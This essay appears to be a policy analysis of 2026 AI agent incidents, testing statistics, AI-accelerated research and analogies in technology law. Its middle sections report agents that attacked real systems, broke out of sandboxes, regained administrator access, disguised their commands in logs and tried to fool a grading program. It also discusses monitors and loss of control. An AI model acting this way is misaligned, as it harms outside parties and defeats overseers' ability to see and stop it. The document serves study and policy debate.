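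Earlier software also behaved differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software, so investigators could find the instructions in the code and ask who had ordered them. Nobody at Anthropic wrote a rule for telling a test from the real world, and its three models responded differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the year on its computer was 2026. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

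Testers have to allow for a system behaving well because it is in a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, or badly because it has inferred that it is in one, as Mythos 5 did. Giving an agent access to the real internet, as AISI did, is the equivalent of driving the car on a real road, but the test itself can then hurt people.

### Testing and investigating a trained system

Testers of an ordinary program can use its specification to determine the right output for each input. Once engineers understood the Therac-25's typing fault, they could reproduce it at will and check that the repair had removed it. Nobody can test every input to a large program, so testing can reveal faults but cannot prove their absence. This problem is worse for trained systems because they lack a full specification and may behave correctly on one attempt at a task but not on the next. Testers therefore have to estimate how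 often a model misbehaves.

If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 trials would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing none, while a company that ran a million tasks should expect about 43 break-ins. A tester who saw no break-ins in 1,000 trials could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 1,000.

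The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of going wrong and that runs don't affect each other. Neither was true in 2026. Four of Anthropic's six cases came from one exercise, whose imaginary target had the same name as a real company's website. A tester who left out that exercise would have missed those four cases, no matter how many other runs they did. At AISI, one agent left public instructions for using the accounts it had set up, and later agents followed them. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, but that doesn't mean a fresh agent would misbehave a fifth of the time.

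Investigators face similar obstacles. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details from their report. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so they relied heavily on AI to read them. They also could not run the model that had led the attack, but they praised OpenAI's openness. METR wants much more access in future, including permission to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

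A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American air crashes. The precedent is good but would need some adjustment, because wreckage shows what a particular aircraft did, whereas an AI investigator also needs to know what the model would do in slightly different circumstances.

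### Whether agents "go rogue"

Some technology writers dislike headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, meaning that it gives human qualities to something that isn't human. Willison (2026), a software developer, described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies", which usefully names the people who could have prevented it. AISI had switched off the filters, opened the internet connection and never told the agents what they must not do there. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a few commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe of AISI, which has no product to sell, or of the Medicare affair, for which OpenAI had to apologise.

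But the tester's mistakes explain only part of what happened. Of the 533 agents that were on OpenAI's message board well before the attack, over 90 per cent joined the attack, although their reasoning showed that they had recognised it as outside their task. Another agent called the activity malicious and took no part. They all worked in the same faulty sandbox, so the sandbox alone cannot explain why they acted differently. Moody himself describes agents that pressed one another to make sacrifices, and admits that it is hard to find other words for such behaviour. We can describe what agents did and wrote without supposing that they felt anything. Calling them "rogue" goes beyond the evidence if it implies that they had ambitions of their own. Anthropic saw no sign of that in its cases, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test.

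Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on technology policy at Oxford, thinks that past technological revolutions are poor guides to AI's speed and scale. Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* concludes that comparing AI with them gives us "a false sense of security". Rosen points out that experts still disagree about whether anyone can solve alignment, and that governments know little about models that companies have not released. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the second point, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led it. However, an official who doubts that the industrial revolution is a good guide to AI's future may still learn from Knight Capital to act on alerts. The false security comes from assuming that once a model has passed its tests, we understand it as well as we would an ordinary program that had passed its tests.

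### Tool or actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reject the comparison with earlier tools. They want the law to treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should have the rights of a person. They argue that AI systems now make important decisions, coordinate activity on a large scale and shape what people can choose, whereas earlier technologies only helped people and institutions do these things. They also argue that governments that see AI as a tool or infrastructure tend to regulate how customers use it and step in after the important design decisions have been made.

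The four incidents lend this some support. A rule that applied only when a product reached the market would not have covered any of them. Anyone defending a hospital's computers should also plan for an intruder that pursues a goal and changes its methods, whether or not a person is directing it.

The idea is a weaker guide to responsibility. Many of the paper's examples, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, are tasks that firms do with software. Many countries already hold a lender responsible for a model's decisions without calling the model an actor. A court can summon or fine states and enterprises because they have officers, property and a continuing identity, none of which an AI agent has. In OpenAI's case, it isn't clear whether the actor would be each of the 1,200 agents, the models behind them, or the group. The company could and did shut all of them down, but it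 might have an excuse if the law treated the agents as the wrongdoers.

*The Digital Gorilla* also depends on an analogy, since it asks us to treat AI somewhat as we treat states and companies. It accepts that reasoning by analogy is a normal way for institutions to learn. It objects that existing analogies have produced a patchwork of rules, but a patchwork can be workable. Cars, for example, are subject to safety standards, traffic law and taxes without any single theory of what a car is.

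They have a point about gaps in the law. In 1991 an American appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had intended to enter other people's computers, even if he had not intended to damage them. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended even the entry into the Medicare portal, and the Australian government is still considering whether the company broke the law. Lawmakers could fill this gap without creating a new kind of actor. They could make whoever runs an agent liable for what it does, intended or not, much as some legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for harm the animal does by itself.

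### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Simple software can also escape its author's control, as Morris found. But his worm could use only the methods he had given it, so administrators stopped it by blocking them. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July did not stop the agents. By 8 July they had devised another way to leave each other messages, and they later used a different flaw to reach the internet. On 19 July agents from another model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

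Human intruders also adapt, and security staff have decades of experience with them. But OpenAI was supplying the computers on which its intruders ran, so unlike most victims, it could stop them once it knew what they were doing. It did not know for most of the fortnight before 25 July, but by that date it had regained control and halted all work with the model chiefly responsible.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more pessimistic. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. Moody quotes her as saying that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is her personal judgement, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance. The attack also faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, and the agents failed to find a general way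 to fool the marking program. Still, security controls alone may not prevent something worse. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better controls will stop similar incidents as agents become more capable.

OpenAI's main answer is to monitor what its models write as they reason and act. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and it now aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting trouble. This monitoring depends on accurate records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had made the record show one command while they ran another. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, also showed engineers false readings, but its creators had built that deception into the code, where analysts could find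 it, whereas the agents devised theirs during the test. The examples that METR's investigators found were small trials, and the agents often openly discussed in their written reasoning how they planned to deceive the marking program. An agent that also disguised its reasoning would be much harder to catch in time.

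## Does AI that speeds up AI research break the historical pattern?

Computers have helped engineers design computers for more than half a century. Engineers use software to lay out a chip's circuits and simulate the design before a factory makes it, and each generation of chips runs that software faster. Even with this help, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, according to an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020).

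AI might break the historical pattern because it can do part of the researcher's job. Design software checked engineers' ideas but seldom produced new ones. An AI agent can suggest a change to a training method, write the code, run the experiment and report the result, and a company can add more agents by running more copies. Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

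### A model of the feedback

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed a model of research in 1995 that economists still use. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI. It gives the yearly rate of progress, g, as

g = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the computing power a company needs to train a model to a given standard, so A doubles when that amount halves. By one simple measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, while a lower value means they partly duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

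Transistor counts on chips grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent. According to the formula, progress stays steady only if λ × 7 equals β × 35, so β must have been about a fifth of λ.

Now suppose that AI does the research, and that effort therefore rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes

g = θ·A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. In this table λ is 0.75 and progress starts at 20 per cent a year.

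| Level of technology | Effort fixed, β = 0.5 | Effort rises with A, β = 0.5 | Effort rises with A, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 256 | 1.25% | 80% | 5% |

When effort rises with A and β is 0.5, the first sixteenfold improvement takes 10 years, the next takes 5 and the one after that takes 2.5. If this pattern continues, the times add up to 20 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite level of technology, so in reality something would run out first. With β at 1, the same improvements take 20, 40 and 80 years, even though AI does all the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

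The history of chips is less reassuring than it seems, because with β at a fifth of λ, progress would have accelerated if research effort had grown as fast as transistor counts. Doubling the transistors on a chip did not have the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, so progress did not accelerate. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimated β at about three times λ, and with those values feedback would fade. Nobody has measured the values for AI research well enough to say whether it is more like chips or the whole economy.

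### Work that AI does not speed up

Effort may also fail to keep up with A, because research includes work that AI does not speed up. Suppose AI does 80 days' worth of a 100-day project ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only five times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains for the same reason.

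In AI research, the slow part could be deciding which experiments are worth running, or waiting for enough chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues also point to shortages of data and of computing power for training. If an agent writes the code for a two-month training run in an afternoon, the run itself still takes two months.

Companies' own measures therefore need careful reading. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools wrote much of the code, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reported that in an internal Anthropic test of speeding up training code, the company's models made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these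 figures.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain in research output from the gain in code. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on the fourfold gain that staff reported in the spring. A true fourfold gain would mean the model was as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking.

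In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision. It reported that this share had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, based on ratings by its own models. If Claude had done that 26 per cent instantly and helped with nothing else, the research as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so this share is not a measure of how fast the research is going.

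### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The Indian Express reported that the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

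METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

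The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. When METR made different reasonable choices in its analysis, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

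METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by about a fifth, and AI accounted for the rest. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

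In informal polls on Slack, staff reported working up to 12 times faster with the latest model. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They are compatible with a twofold gain overall, which is what Amdahl's law would give if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though they saw "signs of life" that it might soon. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it wasn't confident.

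Readers cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

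The rise in test scores is therefore fairly well supported for one company, but the 80 per cent figure is an expert judgement that outsiders must take on trust. That judgement deserves some weight, partly because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the newsletter thezvi, and so was not simply confirming what it already believed.

### When Anthropic reached its own threshold

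Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. By then, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor its own research more closely. The way it has judged its distance from the threshold shows how much the result depends on who does the measuring.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. Some of it came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above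 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document published on 9 November, Anthropic's newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent, since a company can be close enough to the threshold to prepare for crossing it. But anyone who relied on the August report would have had little warning.

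### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI could speed up research without starting an acceleration that continues by itself. A better microscope, for example, can double a laboratory's speed once without helping anyone build the next microscope. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without more people or computing power. That requires each improvement in AI to raise research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements.

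The economists estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would become self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made that research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain, based on what engineers reported after coding agents appeared, was about 9 per cent. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15 per cent to a fourfold one. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, but that it had been strengthening and might reach the threshold in the near future.

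This estimate appeared in September, before METR reported on Anthropic's unreleased models. It relies on engineers' own reports, which are unreliable in the way METR warned about. The paper's lead author also works at METR, which helped fund the research, so the paper is not fully independent of METR's study.

The economists also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could keep getting better at optimising training code without improving as quickly at medicine or law. In a November 2026 essay, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio similarly argues that tests tend to use problems whose answers a computer can check, and that developers train models on the same kind of problem. If so, rising scores would be weak evidence of whether AI can choose a good research question.

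His best evidence is an experiment from the summer in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers and asked the scientists who had written the papers to judge the results. The agents managed the engineering but could not settle on what evidence would answer the question, and they did not abandon approaches that had clearly failed. Ramez Naam, another sceptic, asked in September where the intelligence explosion was, and saw no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

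These objections are strong against the claim that AI can already run a research programme alone. They weaken METR's conclusion less, because Anthropic's staff supply the judgement that the agents lack. They mainly show that judgement is the part of the work that remains slow. Amdahl's law will therefore limit the gain unless AI can supply that judgement too. Salvaggio also compares recursive self-improvement to a microphone too close to its speaker, which produces only noise. This comparison is less convincing, because a company that runs experiments keeps gaining information that its models did not have.

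### Progress before release

Anthropic's work sped up while most other businesses were still learning to use AI, because an AI company faces few of the barriers that slow other adopters. A finance ministry could see ordinary productivity growth for years while the models inside a few laboratories improved at twice the old rate.

AI that speeds up AI research is a problem for the view that slow diffusion gives governments time. Hospitals may adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, which would delay its benefits and some of its harms. But the models that METR studied were already speeding up research before any customer could use them. If the pace of progress has doubled and a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, models will advance in that time as much as they used to in three years.

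The feedback also gives officials a reason to ask companies for different information. Officials can learn little about it from sales and user numbers. They would learn more from the test scores of unreleased models, the computing power that AI agents use for research, and the share of new methods that AI produces without human help. Cunningham and colleagues list measures like these that companies could publish without giving away their methods.

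### Proposals to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, while METR's staff were still working at his company. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and named METR as a suitable one. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. In June Anthropic had said only that it would slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

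Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a second, more specific essay by Amodei, dated 30 November. To improve security and alignment, Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also begun to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though safety work is exempt. Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. He said AI could not yet build its successor without people but might be able to soon.

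A wait before a new AI model may be used in research lengthens the time between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as one of three quantities that determine how the process behaves, along with the size of the gain and the growing difficulty of progress. Suppose a company takes 91 days to train each model, each model makes research 20 per cent more productive, and work on the next model cannot begin until the last one may be used. Research productivity then rises 2.1-fold in a year with no wait, 1.9-fold with a 14-day wait and 1.4-fold with a 90-day wait.

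Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each splitting atom sets off fewer others. A waiting period instead leaves the gain from each model unchanged and lengthens the time between models, so it would slow a self-sustaining acceleration but not end it. It would mainly give people time to study a model before relying on its work. The example exaggerates the effect, because a company could keep using its previous model while it waited.

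Critics doubt that anyone could verify the pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher.

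An inspector inside the company could check the dates and the exempt work, which is a good argument for Amodei's evaluators. The inspectors in METR's study saw a great deal, but the public received their conclusions without most of the evidence, because it could have helped competitors speed up. A government agency could read that evidence in confidence, but then an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, would apply. Freedom Bunker reports that he called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, and complained that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects the largest companies to shape the rules, since they can afford the most lawyers.

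Competition is a harder problem for a company that slows down alone. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is a substantial sacrifice. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Congress could bind Google as well as Anthropic, but not a Chinese company. If Chinese developers did not wait too, a 90-day wait before each new model could use up a six-month lead after two releases. Supporters of the wait can answer that a lead is worth little if nobody has had time to check whether the leading model is safe, though that will persuade only governments that already take loss of control seriously.

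In November, OpenAI released figures showing how the perplexity of its models had fallen over time, and proposed using this measure to pace development, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Companies could publish their perplexity figures without revealing their methods, and outsiders could compare them if every company tested its models on the same text. But perplexity covers only the first stage of training. A company could slow down on this measure while its models kept improving through later training on tasks that a computer can mark. Salvaggio thinks many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics came from this later training.

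## How have analogies shaped technology law and AI policy?

Amodei's control rod is one of many comparisons people have used in arguments about AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in *AI is Like…* (2023), including a brain, a slave, an alien, a weapon and the new electricity. He argues that each directs attention to particular problems and remedies, and he does not say which is best. An official who thinks of AI as a product, for example, will look to product safety law, which may not cover risks that arise while a company is still developing a model.

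People can also pick a comparison because it supports a policy they already want. To judge whether a comparison changed a decision, it helps to know what the decision-makers wanted beforehand, and whether others who used a different comparison decided differently.

### Where a comparison can take effect

Maas describes five stages at which a comparison can influence policy:

1. Invention: after General Motors cancelled an electric car in the early 2000s, the idea of a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles. In the Soviet Union of the 1950s, official philosophers rejected any likeness between people and machines, which held back research on thinking machines but not the building of computers.
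2. Research: likening software code to legal text encouraged lawyers to study what code does to people.
3. The political agenda: campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and landmines partly by describing the injuries. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
4. Policymaking: early debates about nanotechnology drew on asbestos and genetically modified organisms.
5. Laws and courts: legislators and judges extend an old rule to a new technology by likening it to something the rule already covers.

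An analogy's effect on policy views can be small. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies more often than those who read about it as a "virus", but law and order was the more popular choice in both groups.

Analogies probably influence courts more easily, because a judge has to decide the case before her even if no statute mentions the technology. Maas notes that American courts in the 2000s tended to treat search engines like newspaper editors. In 2007, a federal court in Delaware ruled against Christopher Langdon, who wanted Google to run his political advertisements. The judge reasoned that making Google run them would be like forcing a newspaper to print an article, which the Supreme Court had forbidden in 1974. Langdon would have had a better chance if the judge had compared Google to a telephone company, which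 generally has to carry any customer's calls. But the newspaper comparison was not the only reason he lost, because a federal statute also protected Google.

More recently, analogies have been disputed in copyright law. According to Maas, artists suing the makers of image generators called them "collage tools" that store compressed copies of other people's work. Defenders compared a generator to an inspector who measures every picture in a gallery and takes none of them home. In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about a similar comparison. William Alsup likened training Anthropic's models on books to teaching schoolchildren to write. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected that comparison because a pupil cannot produce countless competing books. Both judges ruled for the AI company on training, so the comparison didn't decide who won on that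 question. But Chhabria added that training without permission would often be illegal, so later cases could end differently.

Comparisons can affect institutions too. The US armed forces spent more than a decade describing the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas says this expanded their role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The Pentagon would have had to defend its networks whatever it called them, and a serious intrusion in 2008 had shown how badly they needed defending. The word probably had more influence on the form of the response, because officers who see a new domain of war will want a command for it, rather than the engineers and inspectors people would want for a leaky utility.

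### The internet in the 1990s

The American law that protects most websites began with two conflicting comparisons. In 1991 a federal court likened the online service CompuServe to a library and held that it was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not read. In 1995 a New York court likened its competitor Prodigy to a publisher because Prodigy removed offensive posts, and held that it could be liable for the ones it missed. Under these rulings, a company could protect itself by not moderating posts.

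Congress solved this problem in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects services that remove posts in good faith. Comparisons clearly changed decisions here, since two courts reached opposite results by likening similar businesses to different things, and Congress responded by barring courts from making one of the comparisons.

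In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The administration said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions, and that any necessary laws should be simple and predictable. It also said that governments should recognise the internet's unique qualities and should not assume that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television would fit it.

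People who cite the internet as a model for AI policy tend to leave out that the policy of the 1990s rested on the view that the internet was in important ways the first of its kind. Kratsios, by contrast, told the G20 not to treat each new technology that way. If AI also has unique qualities, applying the method of 1997 to it could produce rules quite different from those for the internet.

Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, accept the usual argument that Section 230 made the modern internet possible. Section 230 let a start-up host millions of strangers' posts without paying lawyers to read each one. But Europe soon adopted a similar liability exemption and produced no rival to Google or Facebook, so the rule alone can't explain America's success.

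Schonander and MacCarthy also blame Section 230's immunity for letting platforms spread disinformation, hate speech and extremism and harm children's mental health. They call it a mistake that lawmakers should not repeat with AI. They argue that opinion has turned, citing countries that are banning social media for children and American courts that now get around Section 230 by treating addictive designs as defective products. Some of their complaint is misdirected, because the American constitution protects much false and hateful speech whatever the statute says. Their complaint about addictive design is stronger, since companies choose their own designs.

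Privacy is a better test of self-regulation, because the companies had no special immunity there. The 1997 framework relied mainly on industry to protect customers' data. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) checked a random sample of busy websites and found that only a fifth at least partly followed the four practices it considered basic. The FTC asked Congress for a privacy law, but by 2025 Congress had still not passed a general one.

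In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) borrow the idea of "technical debt" from programming. Programmers incur this debt when they rush out a product with untidy code, because every later change takes longer. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that Congress has built up a similar debt by relying on laws written for other industries. AI companies train their models on data from the web and reach customers through search engines and app stores, and Congress never properly regulated those markets. They want Congress to rework the old rules and set up a new expert agency. They agree with Mueller that AI is inseparable from the rest of the digital economy, and they conclude that it needs more regulation.

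City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* draws the opposite lesson and recommends self-regulation, arguing that nobody in government can or should work out the rules. It compares today's hostility towards AI companies to the hostility railway owners faced, and quotes an article from 1881 to show how familiar the rhetoric is. But six years after that article, Congress created a commission to regulate the railways. City Journal also quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says that companies govern themselves partly to stave off government intervention. If he is right, self-regulation works best while companies face a credible threat of legislation, and ruling out legislation weakens it.

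AI companies do not have the legal protection that websites got under Section 230. Maas explained in 2023 that a chatbot might qualify if courts saw it as a search engine, but not if they saw it as an author. Schonander and MacCarthy say most people now accept that the law does not cover what a company's own model writes. Lawsuits over defamation and wrongful death are under way, and one has ended in a settlement. Giving AI companies the same protection as websites would therefore require passing a new immunity, rather than leaving the law as it is.

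### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to assign an internal team to check those controls, to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the work.

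The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal means of enforcing the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government will not appoint the auditors and that the text sets no common testing method.

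The accord lets industry lead, as the 1997 framework did, but doesn't give companies the immunity that Section 230 does. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a response to models having done so that summer. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law.

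A comparison with the internet probably did not produce this policy. The administration had already chosen voluntary review of new models in June, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the day of the signing, the White House described "a new technological revolution in intelligence" and ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. The new name suggests that officials did not see AI as just more computing. The light-touch approach accompanied both the internet comparison and the talk of a new revolution, so it cannot have depended much on either.

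The new name could still have legal effects. Maas notes that courts often read a term in its ordinary sense, which may differ from what experts mean by it. If an agency uses "super intelligence" in its guidance while the statutes use "artificial intelligence", people could argue over whether the two terms cover the same systems. According to Business Standard, the order called for a federal definition within 60 days.

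In the weeks after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). By mid-October, the group had adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Baker Botts says it is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after Trump's announcement, around the beginning of February 2027.

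On 3 December officials met the six companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they set:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

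Nine weeks after the signing, the White House announced a timetable but no audit results. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published before the accord, warned that treating voluntary commitments as permanent leads to a decade of promises and "no enforceable accountability". There is some precedent for this worry, since five of the six companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including outside testing of their models, and the break-ins of 2026 still happened. Supporters can answer that the accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments and has deadlines.

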